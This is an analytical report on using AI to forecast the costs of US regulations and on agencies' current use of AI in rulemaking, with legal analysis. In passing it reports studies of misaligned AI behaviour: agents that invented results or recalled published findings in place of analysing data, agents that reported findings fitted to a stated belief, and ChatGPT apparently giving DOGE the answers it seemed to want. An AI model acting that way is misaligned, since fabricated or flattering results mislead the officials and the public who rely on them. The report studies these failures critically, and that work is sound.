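Agencies tend to miss new technology because they price equipment already on the market. An AI with web search could look through patents, trial results and suppliers' announcements for every rule. Such a search might have found the iron-based material for removing arsenic, but also hopeful announcements about ethanol from grasses and farm waste. The AI would therefore need to estimate the probability that each technology will work. Suppose the water-based cleaner has a 40% chance of working at all 100 solvent plants, and would cost $50,000 per plant instead of $200,000. The expected cost is 0.4 × $5 million + 0.6 × $20 million = $14 million. Vivalt found that models' ranges for experimental results were about the right width, but we can only guess whether models can judge the odds for an industrial technology.

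An AI could also catch an out-of-date baseline, like the one OSHA used for its ergonomics rule. But a spreadsheet is enough to extend a trend in injuries. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it. A language model is more likely to help by finding reasons for a trend to change, such as a new state law.

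The measured evidence on AI baselines covers estimates of current conditions. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents with web search estimate 16 US economic indicators before the official figures came out. Over six months, the agents were about as accurate overall as professional economists, though results varied widely. For example, on the February and March releases, all four beat the economists' consensus on payrolls, but none did on consumer prices. An AI could probably help an agency work out what firms are doing now, but the test did not cover what firms would do over the next ten years without a rule.

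For most of the rules that Fraas and colleagues reviewed, firms complied in ways the EPA had not expected, so predictions of compliance strategies could improve a lot. An AI could consider many more options than an agency normally estimates costs for, and search company reports for signs of what firms prefer, but it would still lack whatever firms keep confidential. This benefit is also inferred, and the nearest measurement is discouraging. The PolicyCast models predicted less accurately when a separate agent answered for each affected group.

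An AI can check every rule for omitted costs such as legal fees, management time and transition problems, but putting a number on each is harder where nobody has collected data. Correcting only this error could also make the total less accurate. Suppose half of the solvent plants use the cheaper cleaner, so that compliance costs $12.5 million, and the agency has overlooked another $2 million in transition costs. The actual total is $14.5 million, so the agency's $20 million forecast is $5.5 million too high. Adding the missing $2 million would make it $7.5 million too high.

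Better forecasting can't fix an estimate that the agency intended as a maximum. An AI could easily give a best estimate alongside the maximum, but it would repeat the old error if the agency asked only for the maximum.

Finally, industry's comments tend to correct cost forecasts that are too low and leave the high ones alone. An AI could check a draft equally hard for costs that are too low and too high, but if it also reads the comments on costs, it will be reading mostly industry's. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports experiments in which language models often shifted their answers to factual questions toward whatever the prompt asserted. They shifted further when the claim appeared to have more support or when the prompt described its source as reliable. A hundred similar comments from firms and their trade association could sway an AI in both ways, but nobody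 seems to have tested this on a real set of comments.

### Forecasts in the training data

Because retrospective studies are so rare, language models are trained on far more forecasts of what regulations will cost than measurements of what they did cost. A major rule typically produces a draft analysis, a final analysis, industry objections, and news stories quoting all of these. A model trained on this material might reproduce the usual engineering estimate, including its usual errors. It might also have learned the exaggerated claim that actual costs are usually half or a tenth of the forecast, and lower an agency's estimate without good reason.

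How much of this happens is unknown. Zhao and colleagues provide the best evidence against simple copying. Their agents could look up the economists' consensus and the Federal Reserve's estimates, but their final forecasts typically differed from the consensus by 0.42 standard deviations of the indicator's usual surprises (the gaps between the consensus and the official figure). The agents' forecasts did not move closer to the consensus as the official release approached, and their large revisions did not tend to come just after the Federal Reserve updated its estimates. When GPT-5 explained its forecasts, 62% of the sources it cited were official statistical sites, and only about 5% were the two main sites that publish consensus forecasts.

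That result may not carry over to regulation. Official figures for economic indicators come out every month or quarter, so an agent can work from recent data instead of someone else's forecast, but for most rules only the forecast is available.

A model might correct experts' shared errors. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) reports that a language model combined economists' forecasts from a European Central Bank survey more accurately than a simple average did, and that its reasoning identified systematic errors in those forecasts. But the forecasts were old, so the model's training data may have included the actual economic outcomes.

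### The agency's figures in the prompt

An agency that uses AI will probably give it the draft analysis, including the agency's own baseline and cost estimate. Language models, like people, shift their estimates toward numbers they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) describes experiments in which numbers in a prompt changed models' answers, even when the numbers were irrelevant to the question. According to *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), models can resist an anchor when they are confident but remain susceptible when they are unsure, whether or not their answers are right. A model should be unsure about the cost of a new rule, so the agency's estimate could sway it.

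More reasoning does not seem to help AI models avoid anchoring. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports that no amount of deliberation reduced it. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring slightly on all five test questions, but with so few questions this could be chance.

Unlike an irrelevant number, the agency's estimate contains real information, so a model should give it some weight. But the agency may then treat the model's answer as an independent second opinion. Suppose a model would forecast $12 million for the solvent rule without seeing the agency's figure, but forecasts $16 million after reading that the agency expects $20 million. If the agency averages $16 million and $20 million, it gets $18 million. That result puts three-quarters of the weight on the agency's own figure and one-quarter on the model's $12 million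 forecast, though the agency may think it has weighted the two equally.

Nobody seems to have measured this effect for a real rule, although it would be easy to ask the same model for a forecast with and without the agency's numbers.

### The answer the user seems to want

Models also tend to agree with the user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which a simple statement of opinion led models to agree with wrong answers 63.7% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out that moving toward the user's view is an error only if that view is wrong. An official who thinks a cost estimate is too high may be right, but nobody can check that while the official is writing the rule.

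A stated belief can also influence an entire data analysis. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents the same survey data and asked them how immigration affects support for the welfare state. The instructions for some agents included a paragraph expressing an anti-immigration view of the question, and those for others included a pro-immigration one. All the agents were told to analyze the data rigorously. Each tried 100 statistical models and chose one to report.

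The two groups of agents produced estimates that differed in the direction of their assigned beliefs. The gap was 72% as large as the one between human researchers with opposing views who had analyzed the same data. A smaller gap remained even in scrambled data, which had no real relationship to find. The agents tried different statistical models, then tended to report results that fit their assigned beliefs.

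Reviewers would have had trouble spotting this. Across four topics, 86% of the reports passed a methodological review by another AI. Human experts reviewed a sample of 40, and a majority of the reviewers passed 78% of them.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) found that describing a hypothesis to AI agents as plausible rather than implausible had, by itself, only a modest effect on how often they supported it. The share supporting it was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, among agents explicitly encouraged to search for supporting results than among agents told it was implausible.

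An agency might give an AI its own explanation of why a rule is needed, even if it is unlikely to tell the AI to search for low costs. A trade association might give the AI its objections to the rule. The AI's estimates could therefore be biased in either direction, depending on who is using it.

### Three chatbots estimate compliance hours

A small experiment published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, seems to be the closest anyone has come to trying this on real rules. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours a company would spend on three sets of requirements. One was a proposed federal rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security that would make developers of advanced AI report to the government every quarter. The other two were California privacy rules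 on risk assessments and automated decisions. The table gives hours per company in the first year.

| Requirement | Official estimate | Claude | Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting rule | 333 | 1,140 | 380 | 280 |
| California risk assessments | 120 | 400–580 | 400–580 | 90–250 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 450–640 | 480–730 | 80–300 |

The ranges for risk assessments cover Claude and Grok together. Rinehart concludes that the chatbots consistently predicted much higher costs than the official sources, which suggests to him that officials systematically underestimate costs. Claude did consistently predict much higher costs, as did Grok for the California rules. But ChatGPT's first-year estimate was lower than the official one for the federal rule and mostly lower for automated decisions, though its estimates for later years were higher.

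The official figure is also an estimate. The bureau expected the rule to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across "between zero and 15 companies". Rinehart divided by 15 to get 333 hours per company. With five companies, the same total would be 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's figure.

Rinehart had no record of actual hours, and the federal rule was still a proposal. Claude's estimate was closer than the official one only if companies would have spent more than about 740 hours on average, and the experiment gives no evidence on whether they would have. The chatbots' estimates for this rule also differed by a factor of four, so at least one was wrong by a factor of two or more.

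Three industry groups had told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. Claude's higher figure does not necessarily confirm this, because Claude may have learned from similar industry complaints, and the prompt had asked it to take the part of a regulated company. Asking again would not settle the matter, because a model can be consistently wrong. When Vivalt repeated identical requests, the two sets of forecasts had an average correlation of about 0.97.

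Rinehart puts the ten-year cost of California's risk assessments at $4.4 billion to $7 billion using the official estimates of the hours required, and at $47.3 billion to $74.1 billion using Claude's and Grok's.

### Too few results to learn from

If AI repeats agencies' errors, correcting its forecasts using past results would achieve little, as a hypothetical sample of 25 rules shows.

Each rule's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of forecast cost to actual cost. An accurate forecast scores 0, a forecast of twice the actual cost scores 0.69, and a forecast of half the actual cost scores −0.69. Doubling and halving therefore count as equally large errors, which avoids the distortion that Simpson found in average ratios.

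Suppose the scores have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.7. Then:

- The typical forecast is about 22% too high (e^0.2 = 1.22), so the correction is to multiply by 1/1.22 = 0.82.
- The standard error of the mean is 0.7 / √25 = 0.14.
- The 95% interval for the mean is 0.2 ± 1.96 × 0.14, or about −0.07 to 0.47.

The right correction could therefore be to multiply forecasts by anything from about 0.62 to about 1.08, so the sample doesn't show that forecasts are too high.

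Knowing the exact correction would barely improve the forecast for any single rule. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 34% of the uncorrected forecasts are wrong by a factor of two or more, and correction would reduce that to 32%. The solvent forecast would fall from $20 million to $16.4 million, but the actual cost could still easily be anywhere from $4 million to $65 million.

The correction might also introduce a bias. Under the same bell curve, actual costs are skewed, with a few rules costing far more than the rest, so forecasts that equal the average cost would have a mean score of 0.7² / 2 = 0.245. An agency with no bias in Simpson's sense might therefore produce a mean of 0.2, and cutting its forecasts by 18% would make them too low on average.

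Estimating the mean to within 0.1 would take about 190 rules, but Harrington and colleagues could judge total cost for only 19. An AI learning separate corrections for each agency, industry and type of rule would need far more than 190.

### Testing on old rules

Old rules make a poor test because a current model's training data may include what they turned out to cost. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) demonstrate this problem with share prices. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data ended in December 2023, only the name and stock symbol of the camera company Kodak and the date July 29, 2020, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day. The model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Kodak's shares had roughly quadrupled at one point that day, after news of a government loan.

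Gao and colleagues then tested how well the model predicted share prices from news headlines. Its predictions were more accurate for the companies and dates it seemed to remember. For dates after the end of its training data, its recall fell almost to zero, and the researchers could no longer detect the extra accuracy.

With regulations, this kind of leakage would make AI look as if it had corrected the agencies' bias. Some results, such as the price of sulfur dioxide allowances, are famous because costs came in far below forecasts. A model that remembered them would give low estimates and appear to have predicted the innovation that agencies missed, but it might do no better than an agency on a new rule. Hiding the rule's name would only partly solve this, because a model could recognize many rules from their details.

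Forecasting new rules avoids the problem, as long as someone records the forecasts before any results are available. When Zhao and colleagues let their agents keep forecasting after an official figure came out, the agents quickly switched to that figure. But a rule's total cost may take years to emerge, and by then the model will be obsolete. Researchers could check some parts of a forecast sooner, such as how many plants had to comply and what equipment they bought.

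The other option is a dated model, trained only on text from before a certain date. With a 1990 cutoff, it could make a forecast for the sulfur dioxide program without hindsight. Gao and colleagues cite one project that trained a four-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens (word fragments) filtered by date. That model is small by current standards, and training a larger one would be expensive. A poor forecast from a small dated model would be weak evidence about what the best current models could do.

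### Could AI produce the missing studies?

AI might help more by measuring the effects of past rules than by forecasting the effects of new ones. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, each data analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. At that price, running 100 analyses for each of 190 rules would cost about $32,000, not counting the work of finding data and checking results.

AI agents in the University of Zurich's Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE) choose a policy question, find public data, analyze them and write a paper, all without human involvement. The project's premise, quoted on the catalog page *Project APE*, is that most policies "are never rigorously evaluated". *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) compares 912 of these papers with 41 by human economists in two leading journals. An AI judge preferred the human paper in 83% of head-to-head comparisons, and only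 seven AI papers beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution.

Li attributes about 71% of the quality gap to weaker ideas in the AI papers. That matters less here, because checking whether a rule cost what the agency expected doesn't take an original idea. Execution matters more. The AI papers scored lower on it, at 3.84 out of 5 against 4.38 for the human ones, but were about as good at testing whether their results held up under different assumptions. However, these scores also come from an AI. *HLER* (2026), which describes a research system that keeps people involved, warns that full automation can lead to hallucinated hypotheses and too few checks on whether a study is feasible.

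Getting data on costs would be a bigger obstacle than analyzing it. Fraas and colleagues note that researchers studying the car coatings rule had to survey nine factories themselves. An AI could send out such surveys and follow up on them, but it could not make firms answer.

If AI made analysis easier, it would therefore add more evidence on benefits than on costs. Difference-in-differences, which 74% of APE's papers use, can show how much a rule reduced emissions, but it rarely yields a total cost. The evidence would also remain concentrated on industries with good public data, such as electric power.

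AI could also help collect the original forecasts, which are scattered across thousands of long documents. *Classifying and benchmarking LLM-extracted summaries for policy evaluation* (Dzebo and Kappe, 2026) reports that an AI tool extracted 81,758 summaries from 2,164 policy evaluations and agreed with human coders about 85% of the time. If the tool were equally accurate with costs, and its errors were independent, it would get both the forecast and the actual cost right for only about 72% of rules. Dzebo and Kappe also caution that extraction alone does not make the data comparable. Two documents may report costs for different years or count different plants.

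The results would need checking too. About a third of the 4,946 analyses that Bertran and colleagues ran failed an automated audit. In earlier trial runs, some agents invented their results, and others recalled the published findings instead of analyzing the data. An agent that recalled the published findings on the sulfur dioxide program would appear to have confirmed them independently.

Even sound analyses could mislead if an agency or trade association ran hundreds and published only its favorite. Miao and colleagues propose having AI agents run many reasonable analyses of the same data, then calculating how often the results are at least as extreme as the published one. When they applied this method to the immigration study, 13.5% of the human researchers' analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the agents' results. The same method could show whether a claim that a regulation cost half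 as much as forecast was typical of reasonable analyses or an outlier.

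## How do agencies use AI in rulemaking now, and what does the law require?

American agencies already use language models to look for rules to repeal, draft rules and sort public comments. There is hardly any public evidence that agencies use the models to estimate costs and benefits. If an agency did, a court would probably expect it to explain and defend the language model, as it must with any other computer model.

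### Finding rules to repeal

In July 2025, the Washington Post reported on a leaked plan from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, to rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026 with the help of AI. Ascher and Lewis, who work for the advocacy group Governing for Impact, write in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that DOGE expected to save 93% of the usual staff hours. A person would have 12 minutes to review each proposal the AI produced. Processing 100,000 public comments would take less than 17 minutes, or a hundredth of a second per comment. Ascher and Lewis wrote in February 2026 that the expected surge of repeals had not reached OIRA.

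DOGE staff built a tool called SweetREX, which runs mainly on Google's Gemini model. Goodwin and Salem report in *FAR from the APA* that DOGE used it to review more than a thousand sections of the housing department's regulations. DOGE also reportedly used it to write all the repeals at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Housing staff who disagreed with a recommendation had to justify their disagreement in writing, which made agreeing easier.

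Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes the tool, says it can pick the rules, draft the proposal, analyze the comments and draft the final rule. The government has disclosed little about the tool, and it is unclear how far it has spread. In May, *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry 2026), a survey for Public Citizen, still described its release to other agencies as a plan.

SweetREX looks for parts of regulations that no statute requires. This legal check does not show whether a rule is worth its cost. The solvent rule, for example, might go further than the statute requires and still prevent 300 hospital admissions a year.

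*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) notes that the Treasury Department has reported a tool that finds rules to rescind and drafts the documents for rescinding them. In July 2025, Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin set up a similar pilot under Executive Order 51, in which AI agents scan the state's regulations and guidance for repetition, wordy language and conflicts with statute.

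### Drafting rules

The best-documented case is the Department of Transportation. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to write regulations with its own version of Gemini and had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. At a demonstration for more than 100 employees, the presenter reportedly said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. He typed in a topic and got back a document that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that the regulatory text seemed to be missing.

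Officials' main argument for using AI is speed. Writing a rule can take months or years, but Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted a draft ready for OIRA within 30 days and thought Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes of that time. According to meeting notes, he also said, "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ." The department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, which strengthens the argument for AI but also leaves fewer experts to catch mistakes. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules.

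It is hard to tell how much of this is promotion. Zerzan called his department the first to be fully equipped to draft rules with AI, but one administration technology official told ProPublica that such claims were "very much a marketing thing". McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that the Department of Education is also experimenting with AI-assisted drafting.

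### Sorting public comments

Agencies have used software to process public comments for years, and this is probably the easiest use to defend. Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled at a July 2026 panel that contractors used to photocopy comments, clip them out and sort them by hand (Government Executive, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*).

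The newer tools also classify commenters' views. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to identify whether a commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorize comments and detect their tone. The EPA has announced plans to sort comments with AI under human supervision.

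European governments have similar tools. In May 2025, the British government announced that its tool, Consult, had grouped more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes, which officials then checked. The European Commission has a tool called Doris for analyzing the text of replies to its consultations. Neither tool forecasts the effects of a policy.

Sorting can still affect a cost estimate, because firms use comments to challenge the agency's figures. Suppose a factory owner writes that the filter costs $260,000, not $200,000, because old buildings need stronger roofs. A tool that records this comment only as "opposes" omits the higher figure and the reason for it. AI can also distort the comments themselves. Skerry cites an air-quality board in southern California that rejected limits on gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated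 comments against them.

### Estimating costs and benefits

There is almost no evidence that agencies use AI for cost-benefit analysis. Skerry names agencies that have used or planned to use AI for the other three tasks, but discusses cost-benefit analysis only as a possible use. In June 2026, *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* in The Regulatory Review still described it as unclear whether and how agencies might base decisions on information from AI.

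The American Economic Association's *AI in Regulatory Analysis* (2026) lists a panel that the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis held on the subject in January 2026. The speakers included Reeve Bull from the state of Virginia, an economist from the US Small Business Administration, and an adviser from Vulcan Technologies, which sells AI for regulatory work. Rinehart, who had asked three chatbots to estimate compliance hours, was also there.

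Analysts may be using AI to estimate policy impacts even though there are no documented cases. If an analyst asks a chatbot what a filter costs, or how many plants will switch to a cheaper cleaner, the published analysis may not mention it.

### What the law would demand of an AI's number

The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, let the public comment on it, consider the comments and give reasons for its final decision. Anyone the rule harms can then ask a court to strike it down as "arbitrary and capricious".

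Suppose the agency in the solvent example publishes the expected cost of $14 million, which is based on a language model's estimate that the cheaper cleaner has a 40% chance of working. If the chance were only 10%, the expected cost would be $18.5 million.

The agency would have to publish the 40% when it proposed the rule. Courts have long required agencies to disclose the "critical factual material" behind a proposal, including data and assumptions, as Ascher explains in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*. The agency would probably also have to disclose that a model produced the number, though Ascher concedes that the duty may not cover every use of AI. For example, it would be much harder to apply the duty to an agency that only asked a model to tidy up a paragraph.

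Letting the public test the number is harder. A trade association can check an ordinary engineering estimate by redoing the arithmetic with its own filter prices. To check the 40%, it would need the same model, the prompt and any documents the agency gave the model, and it might still get a different answer because the model's output is partly random. Whether an agency must provide all of this is unsettled.

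An agency may not be able to find out how a model was trained. Goodwin and Salem point out that agencies mostly buy AI under rules for commercial products, which entitle them to roughly the same terms as any other customer, so they usually can't make the seller disclose this. They conclude that agencies generally cannot buy a model this way, use it in rulemaking and still follow the Administrative Procedure Act. This seems too strong, because it is far from settled that the Act requires an agency to know what a model was trained on. They propose negotiating each contract individually, which would be slower but would let agencies ask for audit rights.

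Once comments arrive, the agency must respond to the significant ones. If a supplier writes that the cleaner failed in two trials, citing the model's 40% estimate would hardly be an adequate response. The agency could prompt the model to explain the estimate, but Jones and Ünel warn in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that staff may be unable to confirm that the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. It would be safer to read the trial results and defend a probability based on them. The model would have helped find the evidence, but the agency's reasons would not depend on the model.

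The agency must also consider the comments it receives. A federal appeals court has said that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach that duty, and Ascher and Lewis think relying on a bad AI summary could too. In his essay on first principles, Ascher suggests having the AI summarize comments on past rules and comparing the results with the agency's own summaries.

### How a court would review it

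Under a 1983 Supreme Court decision known as *State Farm*, a court can strike down a rule if the agency considered factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is implausible. The court does not redo the agency's analysis. Courts have applied this standard to computer models for decades. The agency must explain the model's assumptions and method, and offer a "full analytical defense" of any part that someone challenges.

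Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency using a language model would have to explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output and why it considers the output reliable. Reliability would be the hardest to defend, because the agency could cite tests of how well models predict experimental results, such as Vivalt's, but none of how well they predict the actual costs of regulations.

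A court won't necessarily strike down a rule because of a poor estimate. The executive order that requires most cost-benefit analyses states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. But in *National Association of Home Builders v. EPA* (2012), the federal appeals court in Washington said that when an agency relies on a cost-benefit analysis, a serious flaw in that analysis can make the rule unreasonable. The solvent rule would be open to this challenge if the agency had used the $14 million to justify it.

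Courts review the agency's reasoning at the time, usually years before anyone could know the actual cost, so their review doesn't test whether the estimate is accurate. A court can uphold a carefully explained forecast that turns out to be double the real cost, or reject one that would have been right because the agency didn't explain it.

### Would it matter that the number came from AI?

Ascher and Lewis think the Act plausibly requires real human involvement, so an agency could not lawfully approve an AI's work without real scrutiny, even if the result looked sound. They infer this from phrases about considering comments and examining data in the statute and court decisions, which were written with human officials in mind. They acknowledge that their analysis is provisional and that full automation may never happen. Even DOGE's former general counsel has said that agencies still need human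 lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work.

Jones and Ünel, of New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity, expect the law to have much less effect. They think a court will check whether the evidence supports the final rule, whether the rule answers the major comments and whether it makes sense. The court is unlikely to investigate how the agency used AI if the rule passes these tests, and will strike it down if it doesn't, whether or not AI was involved. Learning that the agency used AI might still sway a judge who already distrusts the agency's reasons.

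Jones and Ünel are probably right about the prose in a rule. A clear and correct paragraph is no worse because Gemini wrote the first draft. An estimate is different because courts also review how the agency arrived at it, and the older decisions on computer models apply fairly directly. An agency that uses AI to find filter prices and then multiplies them in a spreadsheet should have little trouble defending its estimate, since anyone can check the prices. Its position would be much weaker if it had simply asked a model for the total.

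Several former officials expect agencies' use of AI to cause trouble in court. At the July 2026 panel, Lauren McFerran, a former chair of the National Labor Relations Board, said that judges look for a rational connection between the evidence and the decision, and that an agency may be unable to show one if nobody knows how the AI reached its result. Former officials gave similar warnings to Bloomberg the following month, and at a 2025 event described in Government Executive's *Artificial intelligence could supercharge Trump's deregulatory push, but experts flag shortfalls* (2025).

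### AI use that nobody can detect

These legal arguments are of little use to a challenger who doesn't know that the agency used AI. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues in *Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) that people who want to challenge rules because of AI have no way of knowing which ones to challenge, because agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rules and AI-written text can pass for human writing.

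The presumption of regularity makes this worse. *When Government Gets It Right* (Kranz, 2025) defines it as the assumption that the government "follows the rules and tells the truth". Courts ordinarily trust what an agency tells them about its process, evidence and reasons. A challenger who suspects that a chatbot supplied the 40% would normally need some evidence before a judge would question the agency's account, and the agency holds that evidence.

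Dooling argues that this secrecy may have been acceptable while people could assume that agencies controlled the writing of their own rules. Contractors had already weakened that assumption, and in her view AI destroys it. She accepts that AI can legitimately help with a rule but thinks people should make the policy decisions. Kranz notes that some courts have recently begun to question the government's explanations, so the presumption may be weakening, but that would help only challengers who can point to something suspicious.

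The problem is somewhat smaller for numbers than for prose, because readers expect a source for a figure like 40% but not for a paragraph. A court could reject an unexplained figure for lack of support, whether a person or a model produced it. The risk is greater when an agency presents a model's guess as the judgment of its own engineers.

In October 2025, two advocacy groups sued for records about agencies' use of AI. Democracy Forward wants documents about SweetREX from four agencies, and its case was unresolved in May 2026. The National Student Legal Defense Network is suing the Department of Education, which it believes used AI to review and answer public comments. Ascher suggests asking about AI in a comment on the proposed rule, which is cheaper than suing. His organization tried this with a rule on federal employment, asking which product the agency had used, what prompts it had entered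 and how staff had checked the output. If a comment makes legal arguments for disclosure, the agency probably has to give a reasoned answer.

### The closest court ruling

No court appears to have struck down a regulation because an agency used AI to write or justify it. The nearest ruling is *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), in which Judge McMahon held in May that the government had unlawfully canceled more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million.

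A DOGE employee had pasted short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. He asked for answers of under 120 characters and never defined the term. ChatGPT's answer was yes for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes. The endowment's acting chairman received the resulting lists without being told that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons. When lawyers later showed him examples, he agreed that some made no sense.

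McMahon decided the case on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of authority over the grants, so the ruling does not settle how a court would treat an AI's cost estimate. The government argued that ChatGPT's answers had not tainted its decisions, but McMahon held that the government had adopted those answers as its own (Ascher, 2026, *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*). By the same reasoning, an agency that publishes a model's estimate could not blame the model for errors in the estimate.

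McMahon also suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what DOGE wanted and generated reasons to match. She could examine the prompts because the plaintiffs had obtained DOGE's spreadsheets and questioned its staff under oath. Courts usually review a regulation on the record that the agency compiles, and that record might not include any prompts.

### Bills and disclosure proposals

Existing disclosure rules are too general to help someone challenging a particular estimate. A 2022 law requires agencies to publish inventories of how they use AI, and Trump's 2020 executive order on government AI directs them to disclose relevant information about that use. An inventory may show that the Department of Transportation uses AI to sort comments, but not which rules the comments were about or what errors the AI made.

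The Modernizing Retrospective Regulatory Review Act (H.R. 67), the one pending bill that Skerry names, would not address this. It would bring AI into agencies' reviews of existing rules and add it as a tool for assessing mass comments. Public Citizen opposes the bill because it expects those reviews to weaken rules. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

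Public Citizen would prefer agencies not to use AI in rulemaking at all. Since they already do, it proposes limits:

- Agencies should disclose when, how and which AI they used, and label any document that AI wrote in whole or in part.
- They should test systems before using them, monitor them afterwards and have people verify the results.
- They should consult federal workers and their unions, protect private data and give people a way to complain.
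- They should publish reports comparing the results of AI systems with those of human alternatives.

Skerry argues that properly checking an AI-built record would probably take longer than having experts build it themselves. This is plausible for a search that has to be complete. An economist can easily check the price of a filter, but confirming that the AI has not missed a cheaper cleaner takes far more work. The argument is less convincing for routine tasks such as sorting comments by topic, where staff can check a sample.

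Jones and Ünel want agencies to go further and invite comments on the choice of model, the inputs and the way staff reviewed the output. For the solvent rule, that would let suppliers and factory owners dispute the 40% figure before the agency relied on it. Of these proposals, only Public Citizen's comparison reports come close to checking whether an AI's estimates turned out to be right.

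## Should AI make the estimates, and under what checks?

AI estimates should not replace agencies' own for major rules yet, because nobody has compared AI forecasts with what regulations actually cost. AI could already help by criticizing draft analyses and scoring old ones. An agency could also reasonably use it for a second estimate, as long as outsiders can find out how the agency got the number and somebody later checks it against the result.

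### Four jobs for an AI

Replacing the agency's estimate with an AI's would save the most time and makes most sense for small rules. The $20 million solvent rule would probably not need a full analysis, so without an AI's estimate it may get only a few paragraphs or nothing. For major rules, replacement would leave no human estimates to compare with the AI's, and staff might forget how to make their own. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) warns policymakers about this loss of skill and advises them to keep the ability to work without a model.

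An AI would make a second estimate separately from the agency's. This would help less if the two tend to miss in the same direction. Suppose the agency and the AI each typically miss by 50%, and neither is too high or too low on average. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two estimates typically misses by about 35%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average still misses by about 47%. The correlation could easily be high, since models learn from agencies' published forecasts. Even then, a large gap between the estimates would give staff a reason to look for the cause.

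As a critic, an AI would read the draft analysis and list what the agency may have missed, such as a technology already in trials or an injury rate that has been falling for years. Staff could check each item against its source without trusting the AI's judgment about the total. But they might assume that everything the AI did not mention is sound. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that people who rely too much on automated advice, a habit known as automation bias, follow the system's mistakes and overlook problems it failed to flag. An agency might also correct only the errors that suit it, so it should publish the AI's whole list with its own replies.

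Scoring past estimates is the safest of the four jobs because no pending decision depends on it and people have time to correct mistakes. It would also supply the track record that the other jobs lack. However, missing cost data would limit what an AI could do, and an AI should not be the final judge of its own forecasts.

### The case for a large role, and a reply

Vivalt argues that where decision-makers have no experimental evidence, AI forecasts don't need to be as good as experiments, only better than human forecasts. The logic is sound, and human estimates of regulatory costs have a weak record. But an agency would need evidence that AI estimates those costs better than people do, and so far the evidence is about how well AI predicts the results of experiments.

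Vivalt also suggests doing more research where the AI is unsure and the answer could change a decision. Suppose an AI gives the cheaper cleaner a 40% chance of working at all 100 solvent plants. At the 7% discount rate, the rule's benefits are worth $19.7 million. The rule is clearly worthwhile if the cleaner works, because complying then costs a total of $5 million, but it loses about $320,000 if every plant has to buy filters, at a total cost of $20 million. A conclusive trial of the cleaner would have a 60% chance of preventing that loss, so it is worth about $190,000. If the trial would cost more than that, the agency should skip it and adopt the rule.

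Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, makes a broader case in his essay *AGI's Bureaucratic Future*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Caputo expects bureaucracy to survive it and perhaps grow, with AI improving how agencies gather information, reason and remember. He also claims that AI "could help make bureaucracy scrutable". In the solvent example, a factory owner could ask an AI to trace the $20 million back to the number of plants and the price of a filter, and to find the source of each. (Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, also doubt that AGI would lead to a bureaucracy without people.)

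In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist James Broughel (2026) replies that officials' incentives hold agencies back more than poor information does. Caputo's argument assumes that an agency's published reasons are the ones it acted on. If officials choose a rule before they see the analysis, a better AI may only give them a better-looking justification.

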